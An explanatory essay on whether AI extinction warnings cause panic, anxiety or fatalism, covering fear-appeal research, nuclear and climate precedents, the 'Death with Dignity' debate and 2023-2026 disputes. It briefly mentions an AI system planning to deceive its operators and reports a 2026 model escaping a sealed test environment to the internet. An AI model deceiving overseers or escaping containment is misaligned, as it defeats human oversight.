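# Does public talk of AI extinction risk cause harmful panic, anxiety or fatalism?

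## Before AI: how people responded to nuclear and climate warnings

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills all or nearly all humans. Some AI researchers and campaigners have publicly said they take this possibility seriously. Critics often call such extinction warnings "doom messaging" and argue that they spread fear, distress and resignation. Defenders answer that people cannot respond democratically to a danger nobody has told them about. The dispute is older than AI. Scientists, officials and campaigners spent decades warning about nuclear war and then about climate change, and psychologists and sociologists had time to measure how people responded.

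The critics' complaint combines three harms that need different evidence. Panic means sudden, disorderly or extreme behaviour driven by fear, such as a run on the shops or flight from a city. Evidence for it has to come from what people do, so a poll in which most people say they are worried is not enough. Anxiety means persistent distress, measured by a clinical assessment or a validated questionnaire, preferably one that asks about sleep, concentration and work. Fatalism is the belief that the outcome is settled whatever one does. It should show in how much control people think they have, and in whether they abandon long-term plans such as saving or having children. In the 1980s, researchers met people who were fatalistic but calm, and others who were frightened but busy organising.

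### Panic and the fear of panic

Sociologists who study disasters have rarely found panic. Enrico Quarantelli began looking for it in the 1950s and spent much of his career reporting that people caught in fires, floods and explosions usually stay orderly, search for relatives and help strangers. He linked the exceptions to people who believe they are about to be trapped and feel alone and powerless. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that officials who expect the public to panic may withhold information or overreact, which they called "elite panic". Most of this work concerns immediate physical danger, so it doesn't show how people respond to years of warnings, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts mass panic.

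In 1953, after advisers urged the government to tell Americans plainly how destructive the nuclear arms race had become, the Eisenhower administration worked on a project called Operation Candor. Eisenhower found the early speech drafts too frightening because they dwelt so heavily on destruction, and he wanted something more hopeful. The speech he finally gave, "Atoms for Peace", described the danger but also proposed international cooperation on civilian nuclear energy.

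In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes the frightening news about nuclear testing that reached the public in the 1950s. Hydrogen bomb tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific, radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90 turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. Linus Pauling and other scientists warned of leukemia and bone cancer. Boyer mainly discusses the quiet that followed after 1963, which he connects with a feeling that the risk had shrunk. Public silence about a danger can therefore come from reassurance as well as despair.

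### How fear messages work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists had long been puzzled that stronger threats persuaded more people in many experiments but fewer in others. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain this difference. She applied the model to environmental and technological hazards in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

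According to Witte, people who hear a warning make two judgements. They first consider how bad the threat is and how likely it is to strike. If it seems trivial or remote, they give the warning no further thought. Her example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. US officials urged tens of millions of households to test for it, but the public hardly responded, even though the test was cheap and simple.

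If the threat looks serious, the person then judges efficacy, which means whether an effective response exists and whether they can carry it out. People who think both are true try to reduce the danger, for example by putting on sunscreen after hearing about skin cancer. People who are frightened and see no workable response try to manage the fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resenting the messenger. The more serious the threat seems, the stronger either reaction is. When a message offers no remedy, listeners rely on what they already believe about their chances.

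Witte also describes a "critical point" at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. People who perceive high efficacy never reach it, and people who perceive very little reach it at once. For people in between, stronger warnings can work for a while, but they stop working if the speaker keeps raising the alarm without offering more of a remedy.

Hazards that people both dread and find unfamiliar are the difficult case, and Witte places reactor accidents, DNA technology and nuclear weapons fallout among them. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear plants, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, which is a question about efficacy. Witte's model fits awkwardly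 with politics. She counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of managing fear, but where only a government or a company can reduce the danger, protest may be the most useful thing a neighbour can do.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest test of these ideas. It pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Participants who saw the more frightening message moved toward the recommended attitude, intention or behaviour by a modest average of 0.29 standard deviations, compared with people who saw a milder message or none. The average effect was 0.43 for messages with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for messages without one. So efficacy matters, as Witte thought, but messages without such a statement still persuaded people on average, and the study identified no condition in which fear appeals backfired. In the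 21 samples that allowed the comparison, highly frightening messages did neither better nor worse than moderately frightening ones.

"Backfired" here means only that the audience moved away from the advice, so a message that did not backfire could still leave people miserable. Just 71 of the samples included a measure of fear, and in those the frightening messages raised it by one standard deviation. The analysis did not cover how long the fear lasted.

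Fear appeals can backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Evidence on behaviour can also be very limited. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, but only one measured behaviour. It found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people took a tetanus vaccine. Health psychologists still disagree about whether fear appeals are worth using, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes.

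This evidence is only loosely related to human extinction. Of the 248 samples in the meta-analysis, 202 concerned health and 13 concerned the environment or society, and more than half consisted of university students. The typical message warned people about a risk to themselves and recommended something they could do about it, such as flossing, wearing a helmet or getting vaccinated.

### The nuclear decades

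Nuclear war is a closer comparison, since it threatened everyone and people could do little to protect themselves. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied the survivors of Hiroshima, thought that most people could not bear the terror, so they stopped feeling it, and that the effort left them unable to act. He coined the phrase "psychic numbing" for this response.

In *Scared stiff* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti turned this idea into advice for peace activists. They criticized the "bombing run", a speech made famous by the pediatrician Helen Caldicott, which described what a small warhead would do if it exploded where the audience was sitting. Thousands of activists traced their involvement to hearing it. Sandman and Valenti suspected that the speech re-energized committed activists and startled apathetic people, but made people who were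 already terrified even more numb. They recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and suggesting easy public first steps such as signing a petition.

They acknowledged that this was a bet. Researchers had run almost no studies of fear appeals on highly fearful audiences, partly for ethical reasons. Numbing is also hard to test, because numb people and unconcerned people may give pollsters the same answers.

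The social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, on average, and about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most seldom worried about it. About 77% supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, but most did nothing to bring one about. Fiske thought this could be explained without hidden terror, since most people do little in politics beyond voting and few expected their own efforts to affect the risk of war. She argued that their calm was not irrational if they were right about that. She also cautioned that researchers who worry about nuclear war professionally may too readily assume that everyone else shares the worry and is suppressing it.

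Activists differed from other people mainly in that they thought about nuclear war a great deal and believed citizens could prevent it. In some studies they also reported more worry and anger, but less hopelessness. Fiske describes preliminary survey work that grouped people by their stance toward the bomb. Those who favoured disarmament were the most anxious, while those who thought nuclear war quite possible but impossible to prevent reported little anxiety. If that pattern is general, a warning that turned fatalists into campaigners would raise measured anxiety, and a critic who looked only at anxiety would count the warning as harmful.

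In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its aftermath. Educators had worried that it might do children more harm than good, and researchers ran dozens of studies on its audience. Fiske's summary of those studies is probably the best record of how a single, very widely seen warning affected the people who watched it.

People spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the film was broadcast. The issue also became more important to them relative to others, but this effect faded after several weeks. They expected the aftermath of a nuclear war to be worse than they had before. Some reported more worry, and one study found more hopelessness about nuclear war and less desire to survive one. That study found the change in both viewers and non-viewers, so the surrounding publicity is a likelier cause than the broadcast itself. Study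 after study found no change in people's views on arms control and defence spending, or in their belief that they could influence politics. The White House and the networks did not receive a flood of calls. Some viewers rang an antinuclear telephone line, mostly to ask for information.

None of that resembles panic, though some people were distressed for at least a couple of weeks. The rise in hopelessness supports the critics most. But the film didn't include anything viewers could do, so it provides little evidence about warnings that come with a proposal.

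The economist Joel Slemrod looked for signs of fatalism in household saving. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986), he compared the American saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, on which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists marks how close it judges the world to be to catastrophe. Americans tended to save less when the clock was nearer midnight, and he later found a similar pattern when he compared countries. People who doubted they had a future would save less, but inflation, taxes or other changes over the same decades might also explain the pattern. Nor can the correlation separate fear caused by warnings from fear caused by the events themselves.

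### Climate change and "doomism"

Climate research offers more evidence on anxiety. For *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), Hickman, Marks and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Overall, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", ranging from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India, and 39% were hesitant to have children.

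These numbers, which critics of alarming messages often cite, are weaker evidence than they look. Respondents could answer most items only with yes, no or "prefer not to say", so a passing gloomy thought counted as much as a settled conviction. The survey included no standard scale of anxiety, no measure of mental health and no question about what warnings people had heard. Respondents who felt betrayed by governments reported more negative thoughts than others who were equally worried, and Hickman and colleagues blame official inaction for part of the distress. Agreeing that humanity is doomed comes close to fatalism, as does feeling powerless, which 56% reported, but neither answer shows that a person has given up trying.

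In *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, Hannah Ritchie cited the survey to argue that the story young people hear has to change. In *The New Climate War* (2021), the climate scientist Michael Mann attacks "doomism", the claim that it is already too late to prevent catastrophe, arguing that it leads to the same inaction that denial once did. He criticized the journalist David Wallace-Wells, whose 2017 article "The Uninhabitable Earth" described worst-case warming for a mass readership. Wallace-Wells and others who defend blunt warnings reply that far more people are complacent than despairing, and that alarm can move complacent people to act.

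The claim that the damage may be terrible is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody can limit it any more. Only the second claim directly undermines people's sense of efficacy, so on Witte's model it should be the more paralysing. A listener may hear both claims even when the speaker made only one.

An experiment in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) partly supports each side. It tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotion increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1%. The largest effects on beliefs (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%) were much smaller and came from other methods. Participants could also choose to do a tedious task, screening for particular combinations of numbers, to have trees planted (*The differential impact of climate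 interventions along the political divide*). None of the eleven methods increased this effort, and several reduced it.

Frightening messages spread well but did not lead people to do more of the harder task, which was earning trees through tedious work with numbers. This is a problem for anyone who measures a campaign by how widely people repeat its message. But the cheerful and neutral methods didn't get more trees planted either, so the result is better evidence of the limits of brief online messages than of the effects of despair. The number task is also a poor measure of whether people would join a campaign.

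Recent studies disagree on whether anxious people act or withdraw. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues, 2026) analysed two surveys of 2,087 British adults. It measured anxiety more strictly than Hickman did, by asking how often thoughts of climate change disturbed sleep, concentration, work or time with friends. It found that 37% had no climate anxiety, 49% had mild anxiety and 14% had high anxiety, though an average answer just above "rarely" counted as high. People with more anxiety said they were more likely to change their own habits and take part in activism over the coming year. These were only stated intentions, and one survey cannot show whether anxiety leads to activism, activism increases anxiety, or concern about the climate causes both.

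The earlier findings that Wolstenholme and colleagues review are mixed. In a study of 32 countries, climate anxiety was associated with greener behaviour in 25 of them and with activism in 12. Two American studies found no link, and an Australian one found that anxious or fearful people took less collective action. *Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* reports that distress itself had little connection with behaviour among American students. One part of the anxiety questionnaire did predict action, but that part measures motivation to act, so the result is close to circular. Some researchers use the word "eco-paralysis" for cases where anxiety leads to inaction, and *Decoding the Public's Real-Time Emotional and Cognitive Responses to the Changing Climate* mentions a study in which more anxious people felt less able to help and did less.

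The evidence is also mixed on whether people who feel able to make a difference are less anxious. The scoping review *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* found three studies in which young people who were hopeful or had a sense of agency were more anxious, and two in which pessimists or people with low self-efficacy were more anxious. Anxiety was fairly consistently linked to awareness of climate change, media use and perceived threat. That fits the critics' view that warnings make people anxious, though worried people also seek out more news.

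### Where the comparison with AI is weak

By 1983 most people had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many of the young people in Hickman's survey had lived through floods, typhoons or wildfires. Human extinction caused by AI has no such precedent. People may find it too abstract to fear, as with radon, or they may find it both dreadful and unknown, a combination that Witte associates with low efficacy. We can't tell from the older studies which reaction to expect, and reactions could change quickly as people gain experience with capable AI systems.

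Experts also agreed more about the nuclear and climate warnings than they do about AI extinction risk. Nobody seriously disputed that hydrogen bombs destroy cities, and climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet. AI researchers disagree about whether extinction is a realistic prospect. Their open disagreement gives frightened people a respectable reason to dismiss the warning, which may reduce distress for some people but may also keep them from acting when they should.

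Climate change and AI risk differ most in what an individual can do about them. A person worried about the climate can fly less, eat differently or insulate a house, with a small but real effect. No household measure lowers the risk from advanced AI. People outside the AI industry can take almost only political action (voting, writing to representatives, protesting, giving money), which works only if many others do the same. That makes nuclear war the closer parallel, and most people in Fiske's surveys doubted that their own actions could make a difference.

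## 2022: the "Death with Dignity" post and despair in the AI safety community

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky told users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, that humanity would almost certainly fail to prevent AI from causing its extinction. He had founded the forum, which became one of the main places to discuss this risk, and many of its users first learned about the risk from him. He had been writing about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI since long before most computer scientists took the subject seriously. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked for years on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend.

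### What Yudkowsky proposed

In "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had solved alignment or was on course to. He expected that if researchers found signs that an AI system was planning to deceive its operators, the company's managers would carry on anyway, because the signs would be ambiguous, competitors would be close behind and nobody would know how to fix the fault. He wrote that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", and that people find it hard to keep working for that. He suggested that they aim, at least emotionally, for the achievable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

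He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
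| 67% | about 2 to 1 | +1.0 |

Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, which is the same gain in log odds as going from 50% to about 67%. The second improvement is seventeen times larger in percentage points, so someone who starts at 1% and measures progress that way may feel that years of work have achieved almost nothing. But ten doublings of the odds would turn a one-in-a-thousand chance into a roughly even one, even though the first doubling would add only a tenth of a percentage point.

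One commenter pointed out a flaw in treating the measure as a goal in its own right. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%, but its average log odds are lower, so someone who cared only about log odds would turn it down. Yudkowsky replied that the long-run goal was still the plain probability of survival, and that dignity was a short-run guide while the chances stayed very low.

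The date confused people. The post ends with an imagined reader asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to work out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later clarified that only the title and that last exchange were jokes. Yudkowsky meant the rest, the colleague wrote, though "0%" was a loose way of describing a very small number. The colleague added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and that they were not all as gloomy as Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who ran the institute, both endorsed the clarification. Only five researchers had replied to the colleague's survey a year earlier, and they put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

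### Whether the post recommends fatalism

Yudkowsky did not quite say that effort was pointless. When his imagined reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he replies "Don't be ridiculous", since giving up could hardly improve the odds. He thought some of his beliefs about AI might turn out to be wrong in a helpful way, and that humanity could take advantage of this only if competent people were still working when it happened.

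But he also told readers not to get their hopes up, and said he had burned himself out and was now trying a little less hard. When a commenter asked how to enter the field at this late stage, he had no advice, because he no longer knew what would make a difference. Although the post doesn't recommend fatalism, it could easily produce it. Anyone who read only the title and the opening summary, which calls survival "unattainable", would reasonably have concluded that it was too late to prevent extinction.

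In terms of Kim Witte's model of fear appeals, Yudkowsky described the worst possible threat and told people they had almost no effective response. He used the idea of dignity to try to restore a sense of efficacy. Readers who could not expect to save the world could still expect to contribute something useful and take some pride in it. His only evidence that this would work on frightened people was that he found it motivating himself.

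Yudkowsky told readers not to run through the streets wailing, because other people would then associate belief in the danger with those who can't control their emotions. He also rejected lying to keep people calm, and he warned at length against desperate schemes that break ordinary ethical rules, which he expected to do harm and save nobody. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and that it hadn't particularly worked. He now thought humanity was more likely to survive if people could discuss the danger plainly, even if some of them reacted badly.

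A few forum commenters did react the way he feared, at least in words. One wanted to revive plans that others had rejected as too risky, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Another could imagine a third world war being a great thing, because the two sides would destroy each other's data centres and chip factories. Yudkowsky told the first commenter that such plans would damage the reputations of people doing serious work, and that everyone would almost certainly die anyway. The comments show how believing that everyone is about to die can make extreme measures look reasonable.

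### Replies to the post

Jeffrey Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's goal but objected to calling it "death with dignity". In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he pointed out that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up results about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. He preferred "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player's outs are the cards that could still win the game, and a good player plans for drawing one, even when that is unlikely. Ladish thought his strategy was identical to Yudkowsky's, but he found it far easier to stay motivated when he thought about playing than about dying. He had also just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

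Some of Ladish's readers worried about the opposite problem. Card players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI, so a person convinced that one drastic plan is the only way to survive may ruin better plans. One reader expected the phrase to help most people but said a few reckless ones could do great damage. Ladish agreed the concern was legitimate but thought too few people were trying to make good plans at all.

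The reactions under Yudkowsky's post were just as divided. One reader felt calmer after reading it. Another decided to work on alignment because they realised that the experts had no workable plan. Someone else guessed, from occasional conversations with newcomers, that the post might be the main reason most of them joined the field over the following year. But a computer science student wrote that it had persuaded two out of three friends, the student included, to stay out of AI safety. One person said they were going out drinking, and another had heard from three people who each lost most of a day trying to stop thinking about the post.

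The post brought one commenter to tears. They asked for mental health guidance and guessed, without survey data, that 10% to 40% of AI researchers were "hurt pretty badly" by thinking about the problem every day. A climate activist replied that depression had left so many people in the climate movement unable to act that the movement now ran training on how to avoid burnout. In the activist's experience, people did not need to be optimistic to keep going.

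The comments show that the same message moved some readers to act and others to withdraw, but they can't establish which response was more common, because people with strong reactions are the most likely to post. Those who gave up on the subject may also have stopped visiting the forum.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, disputed the premise. In *Success without dignity*, he argued that the situation could still go many different ways and that humanity might avoid catastrophe partly by luck, so every improvement helps. This message is more encouraging, but someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the facts of AI can't adopt it for that reason alone.

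### Advice on how to cope

So many people began posting their own ways of coping that Scammell and DivineMango (2022) published a guide the same month, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, which collected and summarised them. They added more a year later. Much of this advice separates how bad the outlook is from how a person has to feel about it. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, for example, rejected the idea that people in a probably doomed world are characters in a tragedy. He saw no reason why a rational person had to be glum as well as worried.

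Duncan Sabien made a similar case in *A Way To Be Okay* (2023). He thought it frighteningly likely that he would die before his child's twelfth birthday, and he believed that many people around him were struggling with the same dread. He advised readers not to let their peace of mind depend on things they can't control. No individual can ensure that humanity survives, but anyone can try to do the best they can with what they have. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by dignity, without the imagery of death. Gretta Duleba wrote a companion essay, *Another Way to Be Okay*, for people who were "pretty freaked out". It puts more emphasis on acceptance and staying in the present.

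People who disagreed about the size of the risk gave similar practical advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought AI would very likely wipe out everything of value if someone built a sufficiently powerful system soon. But in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he told readers to save for retirement, to have children if they wanted them and to avoid debts other than a mortgage. He argued that a normal future might still arrive, and that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a month at most. He added that people who make choices they can't undo find it harder to admit later that they were wrong. Saving, he noted, costs little even if the worst happens, because Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. A writer called Justis, whose estimate of the risk was much lower, reached a similar conclusion. He compared a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse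 with the 14% chance of dying of cancer, which doesn't stop people from making plans.

They agreed less about how much attention to give the subject. In a controversial post called "Here's the exit", a writer known as Valentine argued that much of the talk about AI on LessWrong was a kind of addiction, in which people used intense thought to cover up physical distress. He advised those who had had enough to step away and "get sober". Mowshowitz thought that people who refused to think about the risk lost something but did better than those who overreacted. He wouldn't hide it from his children, but he saw no use in telling them that they might not grow up. Sabien took some pride in having faced the danger directly. A therapist might suggest that any anxious person avoid the news, but LessWrong users value facing unpleasant facts, so doing this can seem to them like self-deception.

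Many of these writers recommended action, with some reservations. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, compared the problem to a cliff with no clear path up and wrote that part of him was eager to climb it. *For Every Ailment*, a speech for one of the community's winter solstice gatherings, suggested that people who could do nothing about the large threats improve their own corner of the world, because they would be glad of it whether or not humanity survived. Anna Salamon warned against treating AI as the kind of emergency that justifies working to exhaustion. Mowshowitz added that people who go into AI to help usually end up making the systems more capable, which he thought made things worse.

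These writers mostly described what had worked for them. None measured whether it helped anyone else, and Yudkowsky doubted that his own method would. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he wrote that he copes by disliking drama and remembering that "it's not about me".

### Pensions, children and therapists

Some insiders did change their plans. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a memoir on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its title from a conversation at a party in London in the summer of 2022. (Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and many work on AI risk.) An alignment researcher at the party said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. He was cheerful and keen to explain his latest research idea.

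The author was in a worse state. By February 2023 they felt a vague sense of doom most mornings, and pictured swarms of killer drones as they looked out over the rooftops of East London. They weren't sure why, but suspected that the winter, uncertain funding and their own anxious temperament were partly to blame. They also describe a doctoral student who was horrified by the thought that AI would kill him and lonely because nobody in his lab took the idea seriously. A year later he had quit the doctorate and felt much better, but still thought AI would probably kill him, so something other than that belief had probably caused part of his distress.

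Several people replied to the memoir that they still paid into their pensions, but one regretted ever having done so. Elsewhere on the forum, a user who had opted out of workplace pensions had also put off having a second child after deciding in 2020, two years before Yudkowsky's post, that powerful AI would arrive soon. A commenter on Mowshowitz's advice had decided against having children, believing they would die young. Other people's beliefs hardly affected their plans. One forum user who expected AI to transform the world soon was still saving for retirement, buying solar panels and booking dance events a year ahead.

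Such stories reached a wider public in August 2025, when *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reported in The Atlantic that Soares was not saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Soares told Wong that "we've run out of time" to build adequate technical safeguards. Wong described the mood among such people as "a sort of fatalism".

That is only half right, because people who had given up on pensions were still trying to change the outcome. Soares had lost hope in technical safeguards, but he was still trying to warn people, and MIRI had by then put policy and public communication ahead of research. The cheerful researcher at the party was devoting his career to a problem he expected to fail to solve. People may also choose not to save without believing in doom. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, another forum user suggested scaling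 one's savings to the chance that transformative AI does *not* arrive before retirement. That kind of AI might equally make everyone rich.

These stories come from a small group of people who chose to read and talk about AI extinction risk, often every day and often for a living. This exposure probably makes them more distressed than members of the public who occasionally see a warning. But many of them have relevant skills, jobs in the field and friends who share their worries, which may protect them from the helplessness an outsider would feel. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so their experience is a poor guide to how the public will respond.

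Inside the group, at least one clinician thinks the need for help is growing. In *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, Ramaiz (2026) wrote that people who work in AI often spend their first few therapy sessions explaining their jobs, and that few therapists know how quickly the field is moving. Ramaiz plans to offer licensed therapists two free online classes in January 2027 and publish a directory of those who complete them.

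## 2023 to early 2026: the dispute over whether public warnings inform or frighten

In March 2023, less than a year after "Death with Dignity", Eliezer Yudkowsky took his message beyond LessWrong to a general audience with an article in TIME magazine. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, and wrote that otherwise everyone would die. He wanted governments to track the chips that train these systems and to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. The article came up at a White House press briefing. One reader described breaking down in tears over it.

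Yudkowsky was reacting to a milder appeal from earlier that month, an open letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders asked AI companies to pause such training for six months. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement asking the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

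People then began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the introduction to a 2026 podcast. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to revive the discussion in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. James Ball (2025) gave it a hostile review in *The end is nigh* but conceded that Yudkowsky was harder to ignore than most people who predict disaster.

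A month before the book came out, The Spectator (2025) introduced readers to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The magazine said that people with a high p(doom) argue there is no point in having children or planning much for the future. Some do argue this, but Zvi Mowshowitz, whose own p(doom) was high, had advised his readers against living that way.

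These warnings gave frightened readers very little to do. The one-sentence statement named no remedy, and only governments could carry out the remedy proposed in TIME. Research on fear appeals gives some reason to expect such messages to cause problems, but the most vocal critics in 2023 were mainly worried about something else.

### "Moral panic" and the cost of delay

Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it does harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made their case in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", where he wrote that the public was in a moral panic about AI. Sociologists use that term for exaggerated alarm about a supposed threat to society. Such alarm can spread without anyone panicking in the ordinary sense.

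He argued that the extinction scenario is unscientific, because AI is software that people build and control, with no wish to kill anyone, and because the scenario's proponents offer no testable hypothesis. He expected AI to bring enormous benefits, including better medicine, and thought frightened voters and politicians would pass laws that delayed them. In a manifesto that October, he concluded that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. He used civilian nuclear power as an example of what fear can do, and thought governments had been disastrously wrong to hold it back.

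Other technology leaders later repeated parts of this. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the AI company Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would suit it. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories. He thought these stories were scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

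The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise. About 60 million people die worldwide each year from all causes. A one-percentage-point chance of killing everyone alive means about 80 million expected deaths. So if a year's delay removed even that much risk, it would save more lives in expectation than it lost, even on the implausibly generous assumption that AI would have prevented every death that year. Someone who thinks the risk is practically zero, or that delay wouldn't reduce it, will reject the delay. That disagreement is about AI, and calling the other side frightened doesn't help settle it.

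One way to defend the first premise is to point to earlier false alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American foreign policy think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never arrived. This is a fair reason to be suspicious of any new prophecy. But the essay also accepts that nuclear war posed a real existential risk, even though that catastrophe never arrived either. A disaster may not have happened because it was impossible, or because people were careful or lucky.

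By 2025, fear had not had the effect on regulation in Washington that Andreessen predicted. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues expected American policy to favour the industry unless far more of the public mobilised, and cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as an example. This evidence covers only one country over two years, and alarm can take longer than that to lead to legislation.

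### Criti-hype and distraction

Scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and exploitative labour, also attacked the warnings. Many of them use the term "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that accepts and amplifies exaggerated claims about a technology. The critic repeats a company's boast about how powerful its product is and adds only that the power is frightening.

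The pause letter of March 2023 cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, disowned the letter within days. According to DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. They argued in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that the real harms were already here and came from the people and companies deploying the systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

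They also feared that people who hear AI described as a powerful mind will trust a chatbot's answers too readily, which is almost the opposite of the complaint that warnings cause panic.

Bender developed the case with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In their article *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, they call for research and policy to focus on preventing people from using the technology to hurt others. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats promises of an AI paradise and predictions of an AI apocalypse as two versions of the same sales pitch. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reached a similar view in *AI going rogue?* (2025) after reviewing the academic literature. They advise regulators to look less at the worst imaginable outcome and more at how institutions use AI.

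The argument returned in autumn 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation brought extinction back into the news. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that executives had begun warning about the end of humanity just as Americans across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, argued that the public funds this technology and should demand more from the companies than promises of growth.

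In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment and into the data platform Hugging Face, and journalists widely reported that it had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objected to the way such stories shift blame. In a later essay, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complained that journalists had let the industry set the terms of debate. A BBC presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said that a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable".

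Accelerationists and ethics scholars attack the same warnings for opposing reasons. Andreessen fears the warnings will lead to regulation, while Lennard fears they will take the place of the regulation she wants.

The ethics scholars argue that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do, serve as advertising, and distract from present harms. Any one of these claims could be wrong without the others being wrong.

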